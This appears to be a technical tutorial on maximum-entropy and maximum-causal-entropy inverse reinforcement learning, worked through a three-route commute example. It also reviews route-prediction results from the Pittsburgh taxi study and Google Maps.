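# Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Posteriors over Expert Policies

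## What can and cannot be read off an expert's demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which scores each step of a task, from recorded behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, defined the IRL problem as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it could sense, and a model of the physical environment. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, quote that definition and list older related problems, including inverse optimal control in engineering and the structural estimation of decision models in economics.

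IRL is useful when a task is easier to show than to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, which involves trading off speed, choice of lane, distance to other cars, distance to the kerb and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each factor. A learner could also copy the expert's actions directly, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the drawback with a robot that has to cross a city. A robot that has only learned to turn right at a certain junction has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited, whereas one that has learned that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through new streets.

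Any record of behaviour fits many reward functions, and a summary of the record fits many patterns of behaviour. Maximum-entropy methods select the probability distribution that assumes the least beyond the record. Bayesian methods keep all the explanations that fit the record and assign a probability to each.

### A commute with three routes

Both families of methods usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), rewards, and a horizon or a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

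A commute is a simple example of an MDP. A driver at home can take the direct road to work or a local road to a junction. From the junction, both the motorway and the back streets lead to work, where the trip ends. The states are home, junction and work, and the actions are the choices of road. Each action always leads to the same next state, so the transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

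| Route | Motorway miles | Local miles | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway route (through the junction) | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Back-street route (through the junction) | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Direct route | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The travel times are based on one minute per motorway mile and two minutes per local mile. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built the same kind of model for the roads around Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states.

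A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. On the commute, two numbers specify it, the probability of heading for the junction from home and the probability of taking the motorway once there. A trajectory, or path, is a sequence of states and actions, so each route is a trajectory. Its probability is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of every action and transition along the way (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A driver who tosses a fair coin at home and another at the junction takes the direct route half the time and each of the other two routes a quarter of the time.

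A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the expert, usually without the rewards. A GPS trace of a commute, for example, shows which roads the driver took but not what the driver cared about.

Suppose the driver cares about time, so that the reward is −1 per motorway mile and −2 per local mile. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. At home, heading for the junction has a Q-value of −8, because the two local miles give a reward of −4 and the best route from there gives another −4. The direct road has a Q-value of −10. At the junction, the Q-values are −4 for the motorway and −8 for the back streets. An optimal driver with this reward takes the motorway route every day.

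### Matching the expert's features

A feature is something measurable about a step that might matter to the expert, such as miles of motorway. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear in the features, which means that it equals w·φ, a weighted sum of the features φ with unknown weights w. They define the feature expectations μ(π) of a policy π as the average total of each feature along its trajectories, with discounting. It follows that

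expected total reward of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π).

The weights come outside the average, so the policy affects the expected reward only through μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations earn the same reward on average, whatever the weights are. Near misses are harmless too. If the two vectors of feature expectations lie within a distance ε of each other, and w has length at most 1, then

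|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε.

A learner can therefore do as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without identifying that function. Using inferred rewards this way to produce a good policy is called apprenticeship learning.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and repeats until the margin is no larger than ε. Some mixture of the policies found then comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it to the end.

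How many demonstrations does this take? With k features, Abbeel and Ng prove that

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories are enough for the guarantee to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. For 15 features, 95 per cent confidence and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, that comes to about 19,000 trajectories. The bound is for the worst case, and the experiments got by on far less. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where moves failed 30 per cent of the time and only a few of the 64 regions carried any reward, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's performance, while methods that copied actions needed many more.

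Abbeel and Ng tested their method in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each and the learner had 15 features to match. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 59.8 per cent of the time in the right lane and the learned policy spent 60.4 per cent, with almost no collisions by either. The match was looser in the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, where the demonstrator spent 47 per cent of the time in the right lane and the learned policy spent 58 per cent. Abbeel and Ng picked the final policies by inspection and had no true reward to score them with, so the results are evidence that the method can reproduce a recognisable style, but weaker evidence about performance.

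The guarantee depends on the features. If the driver also avoids a school on the back streets but no feature records schools, a learner that matches the driver's mileage may still do worse. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation of the reward. The guarantee is also relative to the expert, so a learner that matches a poor driver will drive poorly.

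### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Matching feature expectations is enough for imitation, but it does not determine the weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats this point for current methods. In the commute example, if the reward is a per motorway mile and b per local mile, the motorway route earns 4a + 2b, the direct route 2a + 4b and the back-street route 6b. The motorway route is optimal whenever a is at least as large as b, so many different weights are consistent with an expert taking it.

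A driver who takes the motorway route every day may therefore have the weights (−1, −2), (−1, −100), or (0, 0). With weights (0, 0), the reward is zero everywhere and every route is optimal, so no record of any driver could count against them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy. As a heuristic, they proposed favouring, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

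Which reward the learner settles on makes no difference on the old roads, but it can matter when a new one opens. Suppose the city opens a seven-mile motorway from home to work. Weights of (−1, −2) and (−1, −1.1) both fit the old record perfectly. With the first pair, the new road has a reward of −7 and the old motorway route has −8, so the driver should switch. With the second pair, the rewards are −7 and −6.2, so the driver should stay on the old route. Gleave and Toyer note more generally that some differences between rewards, such as scale, never change the optimal policy, while others change it only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

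Preferring a wide margin does not always help, either. If a driver takes the direct route every day, no choice of weights makes that route strictly best, because its total reward is exactly halfway between those of the other two. It can be optimal only if a = b, and then all three routes tie. Ziebart and colleagues object to margin methods for this reason, and add that such cases are frequent when the expert is imperfect or the model omits part of what the expert was responding to.

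Changing the model of the expert does not remove the problem either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers an exactly optimal expert and two kinds of noisy expert, and in each case a set of rewards, the "feasible set", remains possible.

### Many behaviours share the same features

The direct-route driver averages two motorway miles and four local miles a day, and so does a driver who alternates between the motorway route and the back-street route. For any p from 0 to 1/2, a driver who takes each of those two routes with probability p and the direct route with probability 1 − 2p has the same feature expectations.

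Abbeel and Ng's algorithm could easily return the wrong one. If it started from the motorway route, it would next find the back-street route, stop, and return an even mixture of the two. This mixture does exactly as well as the expert under any reward that is linear in miles, but it is wrong every time as a forecast of which road the driver will take. Ziebart and colleagues point out that feature matching provides no way to choose among such mixtures, and that mixtures are unavoidable when demonstrations are imperfect.

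### Entropy, KL divergence, noisy choice and Bayes' rule

Choosing the least committed distribution requires a measure of commitment. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Among the drivers who average two motorway miles and four local miles, the one who always takes the direct route has an entropy of 0. The one who alternates between the other two routes has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. If a driver takes each of those two routes with probability p = 1/4, and the direct route otherwise, the entropy is 1.04. With p = 1/3 it is ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes.

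The KL divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far a distribution p departs from another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order. Let p be the route distribution of the driver who alternates between the motorway and back-street routes, and let q give each of the three routes probability 1/3. Then KL(p‖q) = ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41, but KL(q‖p) is infinite because p gives the direct route probability 0 while q gives it 1/3.

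Real experts make mistakes, and a model that assumes perfect choices gives a single wrong turn a probability of zero. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The rationality coefficient β controls how reliably the expert prefers better actions. For the driver who cares about time, the two Q-values at home differ by 2. With β = 0 this driver heads for the junction half the time, with β = 0.5 the figure is 73 per cent, with β = 1 it is 88 per cent, and as β grows it approaches 100. Multiplying all the rewards by ten and dividing β by ten changes none of these probabilities, so choices alone cannot separate the size of the rewards from the reliability of the expert. Ziebart and colleagues, who use this formula as a rival to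 their own model, write it without β, which amounts to β = 1.

Bayes' rule turns such a model of choice into an inference about the reward. The posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability (the belief before the data) times its likelihood (the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true). Suppose the driver either minds time, with weights (−1, −2), or minds only distance, with weights (−1, −1), and each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. The driver takes the motorway route. With β = 1, the likelihood under the time hypothesis is 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.86. Under the distance hypothesis all the routes tie, so the likelihood is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The posterior probability of the time hypothesis is therefore 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.25), or 78 per cent, and a second trip by the same route raises it to 92 per cent.

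The ambiguity remains under Bayes' rule. A driver with zero reward everywhere would also take the motorway route a quarter of the time. We cannot distinguish that driver from the one who minds distance, however many trips we observe on these roads, and the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds.

### What is the distribution over?

Every method in this field produces a probability distribution over something, and much confusion comes from mixing up what that something is.

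| Distribution over | Example on the commute |
|---|---|
| Actions in a state (one stochastic policy) | At the junction, motorway 98%, back streets 2% |
| Trajectories | Each of the three routes 1/3 |
| Rewards, or the Q-values that follow from them | 78% that the driver minds time, 22% that the driver minds distance |
| Whole policies | 50% that the driver always takes the motorway route, 50% that the driver always takes the back-street route |

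The meaning of "no preference" changes from row to row. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good paths, laid out like the commute. If the driver has no preference among the actions at each fork, the direct route has probability 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. If the driver has no preference among trajectories, each route has probability 1/3.

In the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, the equations for maximum-entropy IRL maximise the entropy of a distribution over trajectories, then fit a single vector of reward weights to the demonstrations. The text mistakenly introduces the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the equations don't measure how uncertain the reward is. Gleave and Toyer are more careful, explaining that Bayesian IRL infers a posterior distribution over reward functions, while other methods return a point estimate, or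 single best guess.

A distribution over policies is easy to mistake for a single stochastic policy because both can give the same probabilities for any one trip. Imagine a town where half the drivers always take the motorway and the other half always take the back streets. In a neighbouring town, every driver tosses a coin each morning to choose between the same two routes. A traffic count on any given day looks the same in both towns. But after seeing one driver take the motorway on Monday, an observer in the first town knows the driver will take it again on Tuesday, while an observer in the second town still gives each route even odds.

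## How does maximum entropy choose a distribution over an expert's paths?

Many distributions over paths match the expert's average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, following a principle that E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Any other distribution with the same averages makes some paths more likely than others in ways that the feature averages don't justify. The derivation is exact when every action has one fixed outcome, as on a road network. When outcomes are random, their 2008 paper uses an approximation.

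### From matched features to an exponential formula

Write f(ζ) for the feature totals along a path ζ, and f̃ for the average of those totals over the demonstrations. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard tool for a problem like this is the Lagrange multiplier, a number that puts a price on breaking a constraint. There is one multiplier per feature, collected in a vector θ, and one more, λ, for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

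−Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) + θ·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0, so P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) × exp(λ − 1).

The second factor is the same for every path and only scales the total to 1. The result is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ′)) over all paths ζ′.

Z is known as the partition function. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no second distribution does equally well.

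If θ is the vector of reward weights, then θ·f(ζ) is the path's total reward, so the multipliers also estimate what the expert cares about. Paths with equal rewards get equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, or about 2.7. This exponential formula follows from the constraints and the decision to maximise entropy over paths, whereas for the Boltzmann-rational expert it is an assumption about how people choose.

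*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) derives the model by minimising a KL divergence instead. Its reference distribution weights each path only by the probability of its starting state and transitions. On a road network with a fixed starting point, those probabilities are all 1, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the entropy.

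### Fitting the weights

The formula leaves θ to be found. One way is to ask which θ makes the demonstrations most probable. With m demonstrations, the average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ln P(ζᵢ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ),

and its gradient is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

which is the observed average of the features minus the average the model expects. The gradient is zero exactly when the two match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy pick out the same distribution. The matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance of the features, which means that L never curves upwards and a hill-climbing algorithm cannot get stuck on a lower peak. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the path formula and this gradient unchanged.

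The commute from home to work makes a small example. All three routes are six miles long, so a single feature is enough, the number of two-mile stretches of motorway. It is 0 for the back-street route, 1 for the direct route and 2 for the motorway route. Suppose the driver's record averages 1.4. With x = exp(θ), matching the average requires

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.4, or 0.6x² − 0.4x − 1.4 = 0.

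The positive solution is x ≈ 1.90, so θ ≈ 0.64.

| Route | Motorway stretches | exp(θ × stretches) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-street route | 0 | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| Direct route | 1 | 1.90 | 0.292 |
| Motorway route | 2 | 3.60 | 0.554 |

Gradient ascent also converges to θ = 0.64. At θ = 0, the routes are equally likely and the expected count is 1, so the gradient is 0.4. Adding the gradient to θ raises the expected count to 1.26. A second step, to θ = 0.54, raises it to 1.34, and the steps continue to shrink.

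A driver who took the motorway on five of ten trips, the direct route on four and the back streets on one would average 1.4. So would a driver who took the motorway seven times and the back streets three times. The fit uses only the average, so both records produce the probabilities in the table, although neither driver chose routes in quite those proportions. If the difference between the two drivers matters, the model needs another feature that captures it.

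A driver who takes the motorway on every trip averages exactly 2, and no finite θ matches that average, because the other two routes always keep some probability. Exact matching is also too strict when the averages come from a small sample. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire, who showed that allowing for error in the averages amounts to penalising the absolute size of the weights. The optimiser in the 2008 experiments has a similar effect.

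### Backward and forward passes

Listing every path is impractical on a real map, since thirty forks in a row with two choices at each already give more than a billion paths. But the gradient depends only on the expected number of times the driver uses each road under the model, and two sweeps over the network are enough to compute these expected counts.

The backward pass starts at the destination and gives each state a number Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of finishing the trip from there. At work the trip is over, so Z(work) = 1. For every other state,

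Z(s) = Σ exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′),

where the sum runs over the actions a, r(s, a) is the reward of the action and s′ is the state it leads to. With θ = 0.64, the motorway contributes 3.60 at the junction and the back streets contribute 1, so Z(junction) = 4.60. The road from home to the junction has no motorway and a reward of 0, while the direct road contributes 1.90. This gives Z(home) = 4.60 + 1.90 = 6.50.

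Each action's share of the total is its probability:

π(a | s) = exp(r(s, a)) Z(s′) / Z(s).

The driver heads for the junction with probability 4.60/6.50 = 0.708, and takes the motorway from there with probability 3.60/4.60 = 0.783. Their product is 0.554, as in the table. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* why this works on any such network. When the action probabilities along a path are multiplied together, every intermediate Z cancels, leaving exp(total reward)/Z(home). They also point out that transport researchers use the same recursion, called recursive logit, in a route-choice model that Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013.

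The forward pass starts with one driver at home and sends fractions of that driver along the roads. The junction receives 0.708 of a driver and the motorway 0.554. The expected feature count is 0.554 × 2 + 0.292 × 1 = 1.4, which matches the recorded count, so the gradient is zero and the fitting stops.

The partition function Z can be infinite when paths contain loops. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks and return to the same junction, at a reward of r per lap. There are 2ᵏ ways to drive k laps, and together they add (2eʳ)ᵏ to the sum. The sum is finite only if r is below −ln 2, or about −0.69, so Z can be infinite even when every lap has a negative reward. Ziebart and colleagues warn of this possibility, and note that Z is finite at the best-fitting weights when the demonstrated trips end after finitely many steps.

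Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithm printed in the 2008 paper computes the expected visits only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and that many public implementations had copied it. Their replacement is exact and handles trips of different lengths, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the longest trip.

The error can be large. Snoswell and colleagues learned a reward from 50 demonstrations on a 16-state grid with random outcomes, then computed the optimal policy for that reward. They measured how far this policy's value under the true reward fell short of the best possible value, summed over all states. The shortfall was 55 with the exact algorithm and 634 with the 2008 algorithm.

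### Label bias

The main probabilistic alternative to maximum entropy in 2008 was the action model, which is the Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1. It scores each action by the best path that follows and divides probability among the available actions separately at each state.

When the three routes to work are equally good, the path model gives each a probability of a third, but the action model's probabilities depend on the direction of travel. On the way to work, the action model gives the direct route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. On the way back, it gives each a third because all three roads leave from work itself.

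Ziebart and colleagues identify this as label bias, a known problem in statistical models that label sequences such as text. The action model divides probability separately at each fork, so a path with few forks has an advantage over one with many. This advantage can outweigh a difference in reward. If the direct route is worse than the other two by 0.3 units of reward, the action model still makes it the most likely route, at 43 per cent against 29 per cent for each of the others. The path model gives it 27 per cent and each of the others about 36.5 per cent.

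The action model is also harder to fit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in a follow-up paper, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, that the model's likelihood can have several peaks, so an optimiser may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

The path model is also biased, because it gives a route more probability when the map records several nearly identical versions of it. Suppose the back streets split around a churchyard, so that the map has two versions of that route a few metres apart. With equal rewards, there are now four paths with a quarter each, and the back streets as a whole rise from a third to a half, even though nothing the driver cares about has changed. The action model is unaffected, because the new fork only divides the quarter that the back streets already had. Route-choice researchers have long worked on this problem of overlapping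 routes, and Tran and colleagues list several corrections for it, including versions of recursive logit with correlated preferences. Which of the two models' biases does more harm has to be tested on data.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, recorded over 12 weeks. The traces covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, on a map with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions. They split the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too full of loops. They then trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

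The reward had 22 features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. All the drivers shared one set of weights. To save time and limit looping routes, the researchers fitted the path model to a set of reasonably good routes for each trip instead of every possible route.

Each model predicted the routes of test trips from their start and end points. The researchers measured how much of the real route's distance each prediction matched, and how often it matched at least 90 per cent.

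| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action model, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum-entropy path model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The path model scored best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report the differences as significant at the 1 per cent level. It matched about 190 more of the 7,403 trips than the action model did, and about 730 more than the fastest-route rule. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route rule therefore came from learning weights, and a smaller part came from using the path model instead of the action model.

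The gap in log probability, 1.06, is more striking. If the logarithms are natural, the path model made a typical recorded route almost three times as probable. The paper is unclear about which routes these were, because its text refers to the training trips and its table caption refers to the withheld ones.

The follow-up paper raised the scores further by adding features for the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion. It reports 82.6 per cent of distance matched and 61.0 per cent of trips at least 90 per cent matched. Models that predicted each turn from the destination alone scored about 62 and 30 per cent on these measures.

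A later test on taxi trips in Porto raises doubts about the original 2008 algorithm, but not about the model. Snoswell and colleagues used 19,359 trips on a map of 292,604 road segments, with 14 features. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest path. The 2008 algorithm did far worse than the shortest path, matching roughly a tenth as much of the distance. It did not have this problem in Pittsburgh, possibly because the fitting there considered only reasonably good routes.

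### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) report the largest published application in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned rewards for a worldwide road network with about 200 million states, training on 110 million routes that users had driven with navigation switched on. The largest reward model had 360 million parameters, most of them adjustments to individual road segments, and the final training run used 1.4 GPU-years of computation, spread over many machines.

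To make this feasible, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with separate reward models and merged road segments that offered the driver no choice. They also started the backward pass from the best route out of each state, which is quick to compute and already close to the answer. Training the path model still sometimes became unstable when rewards were close to zero, where the sum over looping paths can diverge.

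Barnes and colleagues' new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), combines older ones. It gives weight to many possible continuations for the first H steps, as the path model does, then treats the driver as taking the best route. RHIP is a maximum-margin method when H = 0, the action model when H = 1, and the path model when H has no limit. Barnes and colleagues compared all of these in nine cities, using the same type of reward model and counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the real route exactly.

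| Model | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.74% | 44.75% |
| Maximum margin | 46.82% | 52.20% |
| Action model | 49.88% | 55.46% |
| Path model | 50.07% | 54.90% |
| RHIP | 50.30% | 55.64% |

The path model no longer has the clear advantage it had in Pittsburgh. It does slightly better than the action model for cars and slightly worse for two-wheelers. RHIP beats both, but the gain is so small that Barnes and colleagues count it as significant only by a lenient standard (p below 0.122). RHIP's practical benefit is speed, as its best setting, H = 10, trained 70 per cent faster than the path model. The choice of reward model affected accuracy much more than the choice among these three methods. With a simple linear reward, the path model matched 45.21 per cent of car routes, almost five percentage points less than with the richest reward model.

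Worldwide, RHIP raised the share of exact matches for cars from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 15.9 per cent, and the reported gain for two-wheelers is 24.1 per cent. These figures come from recorded trips. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, also mentions improvements in live experiments with users, but gives no separate numbers for them. In one case, the map had marked a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate. The gate was almost never closed and drivers used the road regularly, so the model learned a large positive reward for it and stopped sending people on a detour.

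Google needs the probability distribution only during training, where it lets the model learn from drivers who do not all take the best route. When a user asks for directions, the rewards for every road segment are already stored, and a fast search finds the route with the highest total reward, which is also the most probable route under the path model.

When a driver follows the app's directions, the trip reflects what the app recommended as well as what the driver prefers, and collecting more trips will not fix this weakness in the training data. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 95 per cent of navigation users on the Chinese map service Amap follow the top recommendation. In the paper's online test, however, users departed from that route on 35 to 39 per cent of trips, so the first figure may describe the route people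 select at the start. Either way, a model trained on such trips partly learns to reproduce the earlier system's recommendations.

### Later systems

Amap has instead trained models to rank routes without IRL. Zhao and colleagues define preferences directly, rather than inferring them from the routes people took, and train a model to satisfy them. One such preference is the shortest travel time within limits on distance and traffic lights. Amap uses a separate ranking model, DSFNet, for driving outside holidays. *DSFNet* (2024) reports that in a one-week online test, drivers covered 3.8 per cent more of the recommended route than under the previous model.

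Maximum-entropy IRL is also used to model other kinds of decisions. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) traces its development from linear rewards to neural networks and covers applications to delivery routes, departure times and pedestrians crossing roads.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits the weights of a motion planner to 900 recorded moments from ten pairs of people driving small personal vehicles side by side. At each moment, the planner generates a set of possible movements for the next three seconds, and the one closest to what the driver did counts as the driver's choice. This replaces the sum over all paths with a sum over a short list. In tests that each held out one pair of drivers, the driver's choice had an average rank of 0.898, where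 1 is the top of the list and 0.5 is chance.

Tran and colleagues reviewed work up to August 2026 and found good evidence that such methods can handle large networks and predict trips to destinations left out of the training data. They found much less evidence on whether the learned rewards transfer to another city or predict how drivers respond to a real toll or road closure.

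## What changes when actions have random outcomes?

When outcomes are random, the 2008 paper on maximum-entropy IRL multiplies each path's weight by the probability of its transitions:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·f(ζ)) × (product of the transition probabilities along ζ) / Z(θ).

This approximation can go badly wrong, because it treats the outcome of an action as something the expert partly chooses.

### Credit for luck

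Suppose an expert chooses between a safe action, worth 0, and a gamble that wins 2 or loses 2 with equal chance.

| Path | Chance of the outcome | Reward | Chance × exp(reward) | Probability under the path formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.210 |
| Gamble, win | 0.5 | 2 | 3.69 | 0.776 |
| Gamble, lose | 0.5 | −2 | 0.07 | 0.014 |

The two gambling paths have a combined probability of cosh(2)/(1 + cosh(2)), or about 0.79, even though both actions are worth 0 on average. The table also implies that the gamble wins 98 per cent of the time. No expert could produce these probabilities, because the winning path cannot have a probability above 0.5 however often the expert gambles. Gleave and Toyer point out that, in general, a path containing a transition of probability ε cannot have a probability above ε, but the formula gives it a probability close to 1 if the reward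 is high enough.

Moving the chance inside the exponential makes the source of the error easier to see. The winning path's weight becomes exp(2 − ln 2), as if the expert could guarantee a win by giving up ln 2, or 0.69, units of reward. The possible loss hardly matters. If it were 100 instead of 2, the gamble would be worth −49 on average, but the formula would still give it a probability of 0.79.

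In IRL the same error distorts the inferred reward. Suppose an expert gambles half the time, the prizes are known, and the only unknown is a fixed dislike of gambling. The path formula matches this behavior only if the dislike is ln cosh(2), or about 1.32 units, so it makes an indifferent expert look averse to gambling.

### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved the problem by changing which entropy to maximise. Their method starts from causally conditioned probability, an idea from information theory. For a sequence of states S and actions A, it is

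P(A‖S) = Π P(aₜ | s₁ … sₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

The double bar here means that each action depends only on what the expert had seen by then, and is unrelated to the double bar in KL divergence. The ordinary conditional probability P(A | S) lets each action depend on the whole sequence of states, including later ones, so in the gamble the expert would choose after seeing the result.

Any joint distribution over states and actions is the product of P(A‖S), which is the policy, and P(S‖A), which describes how the environment responds. The transition probabilities fix the environment's part, so only the policy is left to choose. The causal entropy is the entropy of that part alone:

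H(A‖S) = −E[ln P(A‖S)] = Σ H(aₜ | s₁ … sₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁).

An expert who gambles half the time has a causal entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. The entropy of the whole path is higher, at 1.04, because it includes the randomness of the gamble's outcome. The entropy of the action given all the states is 0, because the final result shows which action the expert took.

Gleave and Toyer show that path entropy equals causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions, so maximising path entropy favours actions with uncertain results. With no features to match, maximising path entropy makes the three paths equally likely, so the expert gambles two-thirds of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the expert gambles half the time. The transition probabilities in the 2008 formula remove the bias towards gambling when all rewards are zero, but when rewards differ, the formula again credits the expert for lucky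 outcomes.

### The soft Bellman recursion

The new problem is to maximise H(A‖S) while matching the expert's average features f̃. As before, a vector of multipliers θ puts a price on the constraint, and θ·f(s, a) acts as the reward r(s, a). For a given θ, the policy has to maximise expected reward plus causal entropy:

E[Σ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − ln π(aₜ | sₜ))].

We can solve this backwards from the last step. There, in state s, the quantity to maximise is Σ π(a | s)(r(s, a) − ln π(a | s)), summed over the actions. Setting the derivatives to zero, with a multiplier to keep the total probability at 1, makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(r(s, a)). Substituting this back gives a maximum of ln Σ exp(r(s, a)), which we call V(s). One step earlier, an action is worth its own reward plus the average V of the states it might lead to, and the same calculation applies with that sum in place of r. Repeating the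 argument gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is the soft Bellman recursion, and its Q is the soft Q-value. The recursion replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman recursion, which finds optimal policies, with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For n actions, that logarithm lies between the largest Q-value and the largest plus ln n. With Q-values of 10 and 0 it is barely above 10, and with two Q-values of 0 it is 0.69. The excess over the largest Q-value is a bonus for having several good options, which is why a duplicated back street attracts more traffic under the path model.

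For the gamble, Q = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0, the same as for the safe action, so the expert gambles with probability 0.5. The Boltzmann-rational expert would do the same here. The two models differ over longer sequences because soft Q-values are calculated for later choices that stay random instead of optimal, and they include the entropy of those choices.

When each action has one outcome, writing Z(s) = exp(V(s)) turns the recursion into the backward pass for road networks, and the path formula and the causal model agree. When outcomes are random, the path formula replaces the average Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) with ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)). The log expression is larger than the average whenever the possible outcomes differ in value, and equal to it otherwise. For the gamble, the log expression is 1.32 and the average is 0.

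### The algorithm

Ziebart and colleagues fit the weights with a backward and a forward pass, assuming known transition probabilities and a fixed number of steps.

1. Average the expert's feature totals to get f̃, and choose starting weights θ.
2. At the last step, set Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) and compute V for every state. Use the recursion to do the same for each earlier step.
3. Compute the policy from Q and V.
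4. Starting from the probabilities of the initial states, divide each state's probability among its actions according to the policy, then pass it on according to the transition probabilities.
5. Multiply the probability of each state and action by its features, and add up the results over all steps to get the expected totals.
6. Add a small multiple of f̃ minus the expected totals to θ, and return to step 2 until the difference is close to zero.

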